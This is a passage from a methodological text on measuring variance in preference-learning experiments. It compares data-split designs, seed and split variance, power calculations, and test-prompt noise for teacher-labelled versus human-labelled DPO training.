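If the pool mixes several kinds of data, you can stratify the draw by taking the same fraction of each. This makes little difference to the balance of harmless and helpful pairs in HH-RLHF, but it matters for small labelled sets and rare subsets. Lee and colleagues used 611 pairs. In a random sample of that size, a subset that makes up 2% of the pool would contribute 12 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. One teacher might be trained on 6 such pairs and another on 18, and the students' scores on that subset could rise or fall with that number. Stratifying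 removes this variation from the measured split variance, so it is appropriate only if a real project would control the mixture when collecting labels.

Recording the split seeds before the first run, and reporting the result for every one, makes it harder to select a favourable split. If the two arms were equally good and each split favoured either one at random, at least one of five splits would favour the teacher's labels 97% of the time. A main result far above its repeats would suggest that someone had chosen the seed for its result. In Tao and Li's experiment, the teacher's labels led by 0.21 on the main split and by an average of 0.14 over the five extra splits (4.81 against 4.67). Those leads are close, given how much the scores vary, so the main split does not look specially chosen.

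Finally, researchers should save a list of the pairs in each set, because a seed reproduces a split only if the pool, its order and the software are all the same. Tao and Li's seed, 22, would select different pairs if it were used on Afzali and colleagues' pool. A list also shows what a percentage refers to. Afzali and colleagues give 34,000 pairs as an example of 20% of HH-RLHF, but 20% of their filtered pool is about 14,000.

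### Four designs for repeated splits

The simplest design is to draw a new random split for each repeat. If 30% of the pool is labelled, a given pair is labelled in both of two splits with probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Each labelled set contains 30% of the pool, so on average the two share $0.09/0.3 = 30\%$ of their members. The same calculation for the unlabelled sets gives $0.7^2/0.7 = 70\%$. In a pool of 70,781 pairs, the two labelled sets would have about 6,400 pairs in common and the two unlabelled sets about 34,700. The remaining 42% of the pool would be labelled in one split and unlabelled in the other.

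Because redraws from the same pool overlap, their results are usually more alike than results from freshly collected datasets, and any estimate of how results would vary on new data has to correct for this. Independent redraws are still the best default because they directly test whether another random draw from the same pool would lead to the same conclusion.

A second design divides the pool into labelled blocks with no pairs in common and trains one teacher on each. This gives a better idea of how much teachers would differ if each had newly collected labels. However, large labelled shares allow few blocks. A 30% share allows three, and a 50% share, as in Tao and Li's main experiment, allows only two, each serving as the other's unlabelled set. A 1% share allows 100 blocks, but independent redraws of that size would share only 1% of their labelled pairs anyway. The unlabelled sets can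 still overlap. With 30% blocks, any two unlabelled sets share 40% of the whole pool, which is 57% of each set.

Researchers can also fix the unlabelled set and draw new labelled sets from the rest of the pool. Every student then trains on the same prompts and responses, so any differences between the teacher-label students, apart from training noise, must come from their teachers. The human-label arm doesn't change with the split, which saves computing. Afzali and colleagues used this design when they varied the mixture of harmless and helpful pairs.

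However, fixing the unlabelled set leaves fewer pairs to draw the labelled sets from. If half the pool is fixed and each labelled set is a random 30% of the pool drawn from the other half, two labelled sets share 60% of their members on average. Their teachers may therefore be more alike than under independent redraws. This design also can't show whether the result depends on which pairs the students trained on.

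Researchers can use nested labelled sets to study the split ratio. They shuffle the groups once, then use the first 10% as the smallest labelled set, the first 20% as the next, and so on. Each increase in size therefore adds pairs without replacing any. But an unusually good first 10% improves the results at every size, so the whole series needs repeating with new shuffles.

| Design | Overlap of labelled sets | Overlap of unlabelled sets | Best use |
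|---|---|---|---|
| Independent redraws, 30% labelled | 30% on average | 70% on average | Checking whether a conclusion depends on the split |
| Disjoint labelled blocks of 30% | None | 57% | Comparing teachers with no training pairs in common |
| Half the pool fixed as unlabelled, 30% labelled | 60% on average | 100% | Isolating the effect of the teacher's data |
| Nested labelled sets of 10% and 30% | The larger contains the smaller | The larger contains the smaller | Measuring the effect of more labels |

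### Why a sweep over ratios does not check the split

Comparing results at several split ratios doesn't isolate the effect of which pairs are labelled, because changing the ratio also changes the number of labelled pairs and the unlabelled set. Any of these could cause a change in the score, and their effects may cancel out if the score stays the same.

In Tao and Li's sweep, the teacher's labels did better relative to the human labels each time the labelled share grew, going from slightly behind to 0.21 ahead. More labels may have made the teacher better, and the trend is some evidence for this, since four unrelated numbers would come out in increasing order only one time in 24. But other things changed with the labelled share too. Tao and Li trained every teacher for the same number of steps, so the teacher with 1/16 of the pool went over its data eight times as often as the one with 1/2.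 The student of the 1/16 teacher also had nearly twice as many pairs to train on.

The scores also vary no more than chance could explain. Across the four ratios, the human-label student's scores have a range of 0.37, which is about the same as the standard deviation across Tao and Li's five redraws at 1/2. If that standard deviation applied at every ratio, four independent results would typically have a range of about 0.76, twice what the sweep shows. Tao and Li report no repeats at the other three ratios, so it is unclear whether the order of the arms really reverses.

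Afzali and colleagues ran two sweeps, each with a single run per point. In one, they kept half the data for the student and varied only how much of the rest the teacher learned from. CW-DPO tended to beat the unweighted method. Fixing the student's data makes this a better design than Tao and Li's, because changes in that data can't explain the curve, though the number of labels and the choice of labelled pairs still change together.

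Their other sweep changed both sets, as Tao and Li's did, and produced the comparison of 70.3% with 69.7%. It also included a baseline, a student trained directly on the labelled pairs with DPO, which CW-DPO beat at every ratio. A lead that persists over several labelled sets is less likely to come from one lucky draw, but this lead only supports the claim that CW-DPO makes better use of a small number of labels than direct training does. It doesn't show that CW-DPO beats training on all the human labels.

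Oliver and colleagues recommend varying the amounts of labelled and unlabelled data, and their results show why the two should vary separately. With 1,000 labelled house-number images, adding unlabelled images generally helped, but the benefit levelled off at about 80,000. Pseudo-labelling even seemed to perform slightly worse as the unlabelled set grew. The best way to measure the effect of the ratio is therefore to keep the unlabelled set fixed, make each smaller labelled set a subset of the larger ones, and repeat the whole curve with new shuffles.

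### Standard splits, random splits and new data

Researchers in language processing have long argued about whether to redraw splits. Many datasets come with a standard split into training and test data, which everyone uses to keep results comparable. In *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) re-tested nine programs that label words by part of speech and had each been reported as the best on one standard split. They replicated the results on that split, but some of the rankings did not reliably hold on random splits. They concluded that evaluations should use random splits.

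Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) that random splits are also too optimistic, because the training and test data still come from the same collection. In all seven tasks they studied, performance was worse on new text of a similar kind, such as tweets from a later day or articles from another news source, than on random splits. In one task, a model had to detect sentences in which two neighbouring words had been swapped. It made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but only 45% fewer on new text.

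Rankings could change too. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one layer from a part-of-speech tagger, its score on random splits fell from 0.962 to 0.952, but its score on new text rose from 0.927 to 0.930. They recommend testing on several independent datasets or, where that isn't possible, using deliberately biased splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones.

The two papers address different risks. Researchers need to redraw the splits at random to show that teacher labels match human labels on HH-RLHF, and they also need new datasets to show that the labels match in general.

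Both papers are about splits between training and test data, whereas the split in a preference experiment divides the training data. Researchers can therefore keep the standard test set and still redraw the labelled pairs. Keeping it makes results comparable with earlier papers and ensures that every student answers the same prompts. Redrawing the test set could also cause a leak, because the new set would include examples from the published training data, on which other teams may already have trained a reward model or a starting model.

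A field can gradually adapt its methods to one test set, which is a reason to add a second, independent one. There is also a case for publishing one standard labelled set alongside the random redraws. If Tao and Li had published such a set, later researchers could have trained their own teachers on the same pairs.

A random split can make the teacher's task easier than it may be in practice, because the labelled and unlabelled pairs come from the same source. A real project might have old labels from one product and new, unlabelled conversations from another. Oliver and colleagues tested a similar mismatch using images of six kinds of animal. Adding unlabelled images from other categories could make the classifier worse than using no unlabelled images. A biased split can simulate this problem, for example by labelling only short conversations and leaving the long ones to the teacher. Its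 results belong in a separate comparison, because mixing them with the random redraws would inflate the split variance.

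## Choosing what to repeat, and how often

Most teams can run only a few repeats, so they have to decide what to change in each one. They could draw a new split every time, retrain on the same split with new training seeds, or do some of each. A poor choice makes the average less precise and can make it look much more certain than it is.

### Spreading a fixed number of runs

Suppose researchers draw $a$ splits and use $b$ training seeds on each, retraining the teacher and both students every time. Each run gives one paired difference between the arms. The variance of the average difference is

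$$\text{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{split}}}{a} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{ab}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{split}}$ is the split variance of the paired difference and $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ covers whatever else changes between runs on the same split. Extra seeds shrink only the second term, because all the runs on a split share its labelled pairs.

A hypothetical experiment has ten runs per arm, a split variance of 3.0 and a seed variance of 0.5, both in squared percentage points of GRA.

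| Splits | Seeds per split | Variance of the average | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.0/10 + 0.5/10 = 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.0/5 + 0.5/10 = 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.0/2 + 0.5/10 = 1.55 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.0/1 + 0.5/10 = 3.05 | 1.75 |

The last design is the least precise, but its results make it look more precise than it is. The ten results differ only because of the seeds, so a researcher who calculated the standard error from them would get about $\sqrt{0.5/10} = 0.22$, an eighth of the true value. Even if the arms were equally good, a t-test on these results would give a significant difference about 78% of the time.

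The second term is 0.05 in every row because the total number of runs is the same. More splits therefore always help, whichever variance is larger. If the split variance were 0.5 and the seed variance 3.0, ten splits would still give a standard error of 0.59, compared with 0.89 for ten seeds on one split. Each repeat should use a new split and a new training seed, shared by both arms.

A second seed on the same split can be worthwhile when a new split takes a lot of compute to prepare. Suppose the second seed retrains only the students and reuses the split's teacher, and all the seed variance comes from the students. With the variances in the table, the second seed would be worthwhile only if preparing a split took more than 12 times as much compute as training the two students on it. A small teacher takes far less than that.

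Bouthillier and colleagues describe the same effect through the correlation $\rho$ between runs that have something in common. If each of $k$ runs has variance $V$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

In the example, $V$ is 3.5 and runs on the same split have a correlation $\rho$ of 3.0/3.5, or 0.86. As $k$ grows, the variance approaches $\rho V = 3.0$. Any number of seeds on one split is therefore worth at most 3.5/3.0 = 1.17 runs on separate splits.

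They found similar limits in their experiments, which compared ideal repeats with kinds that need less computation. An ideal repeat redraws the data, changes every seed and searches again for the best training settings. Repeats that changed only the initialisation were never worth more than about two ideal repeats, however many they ran. Repeats that redrew only the data were worth between two and ten, depending on the task, and repeats that changed everything except the settings were worth between two and 100. A hundred repeats of this last kind took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for a hundred ideal ones.

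They therefore recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible, even if the settings have to stay fixed. They also advise setting the seeds deliberately so that both arms can use the same ones. For tasks at the low end of the range, however, fixed settings limited the value of repeats almost as much as a fixed split would in the example above. The standard errors in the table also leave out test-sampling noise, because every run uses the same prompts.

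One training seed per split is enough to estimate the standard error, which depends only on the total variance. Researchers who want to reduce the variation would benefit from running a second seed on some splits to separate the effects of the split and of training, which have different remedies. A larger or stratified labelled set helps reduce variation from the split, and averaging the scores of several teachers trained on the same pairs helps reduce variation from training.

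The 5-by-2 design separates split variance from seed variance, but raises the standard error from 0.59 to 0.81. A compromise is to draw eight splits and run a second seed on two of them. If each split counts equally in the average, the standard error is 0.66. However, the seed variance is then estimated from only two comparisons, so the estimate could easily be several times too small or too large.

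### How many splits an experiment needs

The number of splits depends on the smallest difference that matters. Suppose that is 2 points, and researchers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that a test at the usual 5% level detects a true difference of that size. With one seed per split, the variance of a single paired difference is 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.5. The normal approximation gives

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 3.5}{2^2} \approx 6.9$$

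so about seven splits. Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors a result must exceed to be significant, and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80% power.

This calculation treats the variance as known. In practice researchers estimate it from the same seven results, so they should use the t distribution, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.45 standard errors. Seven splits then give only about 65% power, and reaching 80% requires nine.

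| Splits | Standard errors needed for significance | Chance of detecting a true 2-point difference | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 20% | 6.1 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | 44% | 3.1 points |
| 7 | 2.45 | 65% | 2.4 points |
| 9 | 2.31 | 80% | 2.0 points |
| 30 | 2.05 | over 99% | 1.0 point |

Three or five repeats can therefore detect only large differences. Under the same assumptions, confirming a 0.6-point lead, such as CW-DPO's 70.3% against 69.7%, would take nearly 80 splits.

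A claim that the arms are equally good also needs enough repeats, because the true difference can be large even when three splits show no significant difference. If the arms are equal, it takes about nine splits to have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 2 points in either direction.

These numbers can change a great deal with the correlation between the two arms' scores across splits. Tao and Li's five redraws gave variances of 0.12 and 0.14 for the two arms. If the arms varied independently, the paired difference would have a variance of 0.26, and detecting a lead of 0.21 would take about 50 splits. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance would be about 0.027, and seven splits would be enough. Anyone planning a similar experiment therefore needs the variance of the paired difference.

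Bouthillier and colleagues look at how often one method outscores the other across repeated runs, and consider 75% of the time a meaningful advantage. Detecting that advantage takes 29 runs if false positives and missed effects are each held to 5%. With the variances assumed here, outscoring the other method in 75% of runs corresponds to a true lead of only about 1.3 points. They need 29 runs rather than nine because they look for a smaller effect and accept fewer misses.

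Most published guidance on how many seeds to use comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from small numbers of runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task, identical except for their seeds. When the researchers divided the runs into two groups of five, the groups differed with a p-value of 0.0016. Their test compared whole training curves, whose points are presumably strongly correlated, so the p-value probably overstates the difference. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer compared only final performance, and two groups of five runs of the same algorithm still differed with a p-value of 0.031.

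Colas and colleagues also compared two different algorithms. Five runs of each gave average scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and the difference was not significant by a t-test. They calculated that five runs of each would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time, and ten would miss it 19% of the time. When they ran ten of each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

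That calculation relied on standard deviations estimated from only five runs, which makes them unreliable. In another example, Colas and colleagues show that a researcher who estimates a standard deviation at 0.6 when it is really 1.0, an ordinary error with five runs, would choose seven runs per algorithm when 17 are needed. With the same error in the preference example, a researcher would choose five splits instead of nine, and five splits would give only 44% power.

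They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot study and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation suggests. The second recommendation also applies to preference experiments, but a pilot of 20 splits would be more than twice the size of the nine-split experiment it was meant to plan. It makes more sense to start by assuming a cautiously high variance. Researchers should also fix the number of splits in advance. If they test after every new split and stop at the first significant result, they will find false differences more than 5% of the time.

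Three repeats are especially weak evidence when training occasionally fails. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online DPO, in which the model generates new responses during training and a judge labels them. It compared labelling random pairs with labelling pairs that an algorithm selected as informative, using three seeds for each. In one setting, a Llama-3.2-3B model reached an average win rate of 73.7% with random pairs (standard deviation 38.7 points) and 96.5% with selected pairs (standard deviation 0.3 points).

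The 23-point gap is not decisive, because its standard error is about 22 points. The random arm's figures are consistent with two runs near 96% and one that collapsed to about 29%. Oh and colleagues attribute the high variance in their harmlessness experiments to collapses in individual seeds, and suggest that selecting pairs may prevent them. Three seeds are too few to tell, since a method that collapsed in a third of its runs would still show no collapse in three seeds 30% of the time. Oh and colleagues also kept the prompts and the subsampling procedure the same for every seed, so the spread presumably reflects training and response generation, and new data could add to it.

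### When full repeats cost too much

Afzali and colleagues said they used single runs because repeating them would take too much computation, which is a serious objection. One comparison across nine splits requires nine teachers and 18 students. A team with a fixed amount of computation has to give up something else, such as further datasets, larger students or tests of individual design choices.

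Only the comparisons behind the main claim need full repeats. Running one comparison on nine splits takes about as much compute as running nine different comparisons once each. Researchers could repeat the central comparison and present the others as exploratory. Keeping the training settings fixed reduces the compute further. A team without the compute for nine full repeats can use several less demanding checks, though each covers only part of the pipeline.

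**Retraining only the teacher.** When 30% of Afzali and colleagues' pool is labelled, an OPT-125M teacher trains on about 21,000 pairs, while each OPT-1.3B student trains on about 50,000. If training compute is proportional to model size times the number of pairs, the two students in one repeat need nearly 50 times as much compute as the teacher. A team without enough compute for a second pair of students can therefore probably still train 20 or 30 more teachers.

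The teachers need to label the same pairs, since otherwise differences between the pairs would look like differences between the teachers. The simplest way is to keep a few thousand pairs out of every labelled set, train one teacher per split, and measure how often two teachers from different splits disagree on the held-out pairs. This rate can then be compared with the rate for teachers trained on the same split with different seeds. If teachers from different splits disagree on 20% of pairs and teachers from the same split on 18%, most of the disagreement comes from random variation in training rather than from the choice of labelled pairs. With 5,000 held-out pairs, the disagreement rate between any two teachers has a sampling error of about 0.6 points.

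Counting disagreements gives every flipped label the same weight, although Tao and Li's experiments suggest that flips on close pairs hardly affect the student. It is therefore useful to also measure the average gold reward of the responses that each teacher prefers. The gold reward model has to score the common pairs only once, however many teachers there are. If this average barely changes between splits, the flips are probably harmless by the metric later used to evaluate the students.

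High agreement would show that the split has little effect through the teacher, but the split could still have an effect through the unlabelled pairs. Low agreement wouldn't show that the conclusion is wrong, but researchers could then run the full pipeline on the splits with the highest and lowest average gold rewards. It would be reassuring if the arms compared the same way on both. Researchers can't use these results to estimate the variance, though, because the two splits are not a random sample.

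**Repeating at a smaller scale.** Tao and Li redrew the split only for their smallest student. Repeating at a smaller scale tests the whole pipeline, including the students, and can expose a result that changes direction from split to split. But the variance is hard to extrapolate to larger models. In Oh and colleagues' experiments on harmlessness, three models with between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters were trained on randomly chosen pairs with the same judge, and the standard deviations of their win rates were 1.3, 32.3 and 38.7 points. If models of such similar size can differ this much, the variance of a 1.3-billion-parameter student is a poor estimate of the variance of a 13-billion-parameter one.

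Shrinking the pool of labelled pairs has a more predictable effect than shrinking the student. With a tenth as many pairs, chance differences between labelled sets are about three times as large, so teachers will usually vary more than in the full experiment. A conclusion that holds on many small pools therefore probably doesn't depend on the split at full size, though a conclusion that fails on small pools might still hold with more labels.

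In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) trained two preference models, A and B, on non-overlapping sets of 10,000 examples. They then used best-of-$n$ selection, which generates $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one that a preference model scores highest. Model A selected from up to 256 responses to each of 100 prompts, and both models scored the selected responses. The gap between their scores grew as $n$ increased.

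Part of this growth is unavoidable. Model A tends to overrate its top choice, and the overrating gets worse when there are more responses to choose from. If the two models' scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, the gap averages 0.35 standard deviations at $n = 16$ and 0.57 at $n = 256$, even though the models disagree no more than before. Judging the size of the gap therefore requires a comparison. Go and colleagues used the gap for another kind of preference model, in which a language model rates a response on features such as helpfulness and readability, and a simple regression combines the ratings. Two models of this kind stayed much closer together. They have only 14 coefficients to fit, so the choice of data can affect them less, though they could also share the same mistakes.

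A better comparison for checking a split is a third model trained on A's data with a different seed. Without it, the gap mixes the effect of the data with the effect of randomness in training. The test also uses newly generated responses, so it is most relevant when the teacher will label the student's own outputs. It probably exaggerates the problem for a teacher that only labels existing pairs, as does Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-16 comparison. Because the test compares only two models, it does not reliably estimate how much a larger number of teachers would vary.

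### Finding the few examples that reverse a result

Another check that takes little compute is to find the smallest number of examples whose removal would change the conclusion. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) introduced a fast way to do this and applied it to well-known studies in economics. Removing less than 1% of the data reversed some of the studies' findings, even when the standard errors were small.

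Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, adapted the method to leaderboards. These fit a Bradley-Terry model to votes between language models, so that each model gets a score. Let $\hat{\Delta}$ be the score gap between two models, and give every vote $i$ a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the vote stays and 0 if it goes. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the method estimates the gap after removal as

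$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{after}} \approx \hat{\Delta} - \sum_{i \in \text{removed}} \frac{\partial \hat{\Delta}}{\partial w_i}$$

Each derivative measures how much one vote contributes to the gap. The method removes the votes with the largest contributions, then refits the model to check that the ranking changes. On about 50,000 votes, this took under three minutes on a personal computer. Because of the refit, any reversal the method finds is real, but it can miss reversals, so finding none doesn't prove that the ranking is robust.

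On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on pairs of answers, removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. This sensitivity depends heavily on how close the leaders are. It also occurs outside language models. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games swapped the top two teams in a similar ranking.

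These numbers describe a worst case. If someone removed two Chatbot Arena votes at random, the chance of picking those particular two would be about one in 1.65 billion. Redrawing a split changes far more examples, but it chooses them without regard to the result, so most of their effects cancel. The removal check picks only examples that push the result in the same direction, so their effects add up.

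For normally distributed results with standard deviation $\sigma$, removing the most favourable 1% lowers the average by about $0.027\sigma$ at any sample size, while the standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, shrinks as the number of results $N$ grows. Beyond about 5,300 results, removing that 1% can erase a statistically significant difference. A reversal after a few removals therefore doesn't show that another random split would change the conclusion, and the number of removals can't serve as a variance or go into a confidence interval.

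The check is still useful for a different concern, such as whether a few careless annotators or unusual prompts decided the result. It is easiest to apply to the final evaluation. If Afzali and colleagues used all 3,805 test prompts, removing 24 (0.6%) on which only the CW-DPO student beat its starting model would reverse that student's lead of 70.3% to 69.7%. Finding those prompts requires no approximation.

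Applying the method to the teacher's training data is harder. The leaderboard calculation is fast because a Bradley-Terry ranking fits only one score per model. A teacher that trains only a final scoring layer on top of a frozen language model is almost as simple, so the method could identify the labelled pairs that most affect its pseudo-labels. The approximation is less reliable when the whole network is trained. Confirming that a few labelled pairs reverse the final comparison would also require retraining the teacher and its student, which takes about as much compute as the teacher-label half of a new split.

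## Estimating the variance and the interval

After the repeats, researchers have a list of paired differences between the arms and need their average with a margin of error. The calculation is short, but researchers can easily get it wrong by treating runs on the same split as independent or by ignoring noise from the test prompts.

### Standard deviation, standard error and t interval

Let $D_1, \dots, D_n$ be the paired differences from $n$ splits, with one number per split. If a split has several training seeds, $D_i$ is the average over them. Then

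$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (D_i - \bar{D})^2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and the 95% t interval is $\bar{D} \pm t_{n-1} \times \text{SE}$. The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ is the threshold of the t-test, 2.78 for five splits and 2.26 for ten.

The standard deviation $s$ measures how far the result of a single split typically lies from the average. Adding splits improves the estimate of $s$ but doesn't make $s$ smaller. The standard error measures the uncertainty in the average, and shrinks as splits are added. The interval is also for the average, so many single splits would give results outside it. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true average difference.

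Across Tao and Li's five redraws, the teacher-label arm had a standard deviation of about 0.35 points of gold reward, so the standard error of its average is about 0.15. A reader who sees only "4.81 ± 0.35" can't tell whether 0.35 is the standard deviation or the standard error. A checklist for authors, reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), therefore includes stating which of the two an error bar shows and which source of variation it captures.

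### A worked example with five splits

This example uses invented paired differences in GRA points (teacher labels minus human labels) for five splits with two training seeds each.

| Split | One seed | Other seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The mean of the five averages is 1.3. The two seeds differ by one point on every split. The variance of two numbers is half their squared difference, so the seed variance is 0.5 on each split and overall.

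The split averages deviate from 1.3 by 1.2, −1.3, 2.2, 0.2 and −2.3. The squares of these deviations add up to 13.3, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 3.325. This is slightly more than the split variance, because averaging two seeds leaves half the seed variance in each average:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{split}} \approx 3.325 - \frac{0.5}{2} = 3.075$$

The interval doesn't require this separation. With the split as the unit of analysis, the standard error is $\sqrt{3.325/5} = 0.82$, and the 95% interval is $1.3 \pm 2.78 \times 0.82$, or −0.96 to 3.56.

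A researcher who treated the ten runs as independent would calculate a standard deviation of 1.80, a standard error of $1.80/\sqrt{10} = 0.57$ and an interval from 0.01 to 2.59, which wrongly excludes zero. With these variances, two runs on the same split have a correlation of $3.075/3.575 = 0.86$, so the ten runs provide only about as much information as 5.4 independent ones. The multiplier is also too small because it is based on ten independent results instead of five.

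Someone who had drawn only the third split would have been even more confident. Its two differences, 4.0 and 3.0, average 3.5 with a standard error of 0.5, so the average is seven standard errors above zero. A t interval from two results uses a multiplier of 12.7 and runs from −2.9 to 9.9, which is at least wide enough to make clear how little two results can show. More seeds would remove that warning. With ten seeds on the third split, the same average and the same seed variance, the interval would run from 3.0 to 4.0, far above the average of 1.3 over all five splits.

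The estimate of the split variance is uncertain. If the split averages are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from 1.1 to 5.2 points, around an estimate of 1.8. The subtraction can give a negative estimate of the split variance when the averages lie close together. Researchers usually report a negative estimate as zero, but this doesn't show that the split has no effect.

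A team that repeats the experiment on one new split with two seeds should expect a difference within $\bar{D} \pm t_{n-1}\, s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$, which here runs from −4.2 to 6.8. A replication that found a 3-point lead for human labels would therefore be consistent with these results.

### Noise from the test prompts

All five splits would normally use the same test prompts, so the interval from −0.96 to 3.56 leaves out the possibility that other prompts would have favoured the other arm. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error of a model's average score is then the standard deviation of its scores across prompts, divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the number of prompts. For GRA, where each prompt is a win or a loss, this becomes the binomial standard error:

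$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The average gold reward needs the general version, because its scores are not just zeros and ones.

The binomial formula applies directly to CW-DPO's lead of 70.3% to 69.7% over DPO on all the human labels. If Afzali and colleagues used all 3,805 HH-RLHF test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 0.74 points. Treating the two as independent, the difference has a standard error of

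$$\sqrt{0.74^2 + 0.74^2} \approx 1.05 \text{ points}$$

The lead of 0.6 points then has a 95% interval from −1.5 to 2.7. This interval reflects only the uncertainty from the prompts, with both students fixed. Redrawing the split or retraining would add to that uncertainty.

The calculation is too pessimistic if both students answered the same prompts, because pairing then cancels the difficulty they share. Miller gives the standard error of a paired comparison as

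$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,\text{Corr}(A,B)}$$

With a correlation of 0.5 between the students' wins, the standard error would fall to 0.74 points and the interval would run from −0.9 to 2.1. The interval would exclude zero only if the correlation were above about 0.91.

The lead amounts to about 23 prompts, and whether it is significant depends on the number of prompts that exactly one of the two students won. If their wins were unrelated, there would be about 1,600 such prompts, and a net lead of 23 could easily be chance. The lead would be significant only if there were fewer than about 140. The published percentages don't include this count, so researchers need to save the result for each prompt. Even with a correlation of 0.5, Miller's sample-size formula requires about 46,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting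 a true difference of 0.6 points.

Afzali and colleagues don't state how many prompts they sampled for the test set, so it may also have been much smaller than 3,805. In an appendix on variance, they scored each 13- or 14-billion-parameter student on three non-overlapping subsets of the test set. If each subset were a third of 3,805 prompts, binomial noise would give standard deviations of about 1.0 to 1.4 points. The 18 standard deviations they report for HH-RLHF are typically about 2.9 points, which is what subsets of roughly 220 prompts would produce. If the whole test set had about 660 prompts, the unpaired standard error of the 0.6-point lead would be 2.5 points instead of 1.05. A different mix of harmless and helpful prompts in each subset could also explain the spread, though TL;DR has no such mix and its results vary by about as much.

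These standard deviations come from testing each student on different prompts. No model was retrained, so the standard deviations don't measure how much the results would vary with a different data split or training seed.

**Related prompts.** Both formulas assume that the prompts are independent. A test set that contains several prompts from one conversation, or several questions about one text, has less information than its size suggests. The remedy is to add up the deviations within each group, or cluster, before squaring them. For paired differences $d_i$ on $n$ prompts,

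$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

where $c$ runs over the clusters. If a student does unusually well on one prompt of a conversation and also on the others, the deviations add up and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for single scores of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 and the clustered one was 1.34, about three times as large. The 9,622 questions thus gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The size of the correction depends on how similar the scores within a cluster are, so researchers have to calculate it for their own test set.

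Afzali and colleagues generated responses at a temperature of 0.95, at which a model usually gives a different answer each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Pairing removes much of the data noise but leaves the prediction noise, because the two students generate their responses independently. Averaging scores over several responses per prompt reduces prediction noise.

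In Miller's example with right-or-wrong answers and evenly spread difficulty, sampling two responses per question lowers the variance of a model's score by a third, and sampling four lowers it by half. More responses can't lower it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Each prompt still counts once, with its average score, because counting the responses separately would repeat the mistake made with the ten runs. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. Doing so changes the behaviour under test and can turn variation between responses into variation between questions, which resampling can't reduce.

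**Adding the prompts to the split interval.** To estimate the test-sampling noise of an average over several splits, researchers can average the paired difference on each prompt over all the runs and then calculate the standard error across prompts, clustered if necessary. Suppose that this comes to 0.5 points in the worked example. Combined with the standard error across splits, it gives

$$\sqrt{0.82^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.96$$

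and, with the same multiplier of 2.78, an interval from −1.4 to 4.0. The sum is slightly too large, because both parts include some of the randomness of individual runs, but with thousands of prompts the excess is usually small. More splits would shrink the first part and leave the second almost unchanged.

Neither of these two parts is a safe estimate of the other. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained the same image classifier 60,000 times and tested it on a fixed set of 10,000 images. Its average accuracy was 94.41%, for which the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The actual standard deviation between runs was about 0.15 points, which makes the variance about 2.5 times smaller than the binomial variance. Most images were presumably easy or hard for every run, so retraining changed the result on relatively few of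 them. The binomial formula also includes variation from drawing easier or harder images, which doesn't occur with a fixed test set.

### When overlapping splits need a correction

Whether to correct for the overlap between redraws depends on what the average should estimate. If researchers want the average result over all possible splits of their pool, the t interval needs no correction, because independent redraws give independent samples of those results even when the splits share examples.

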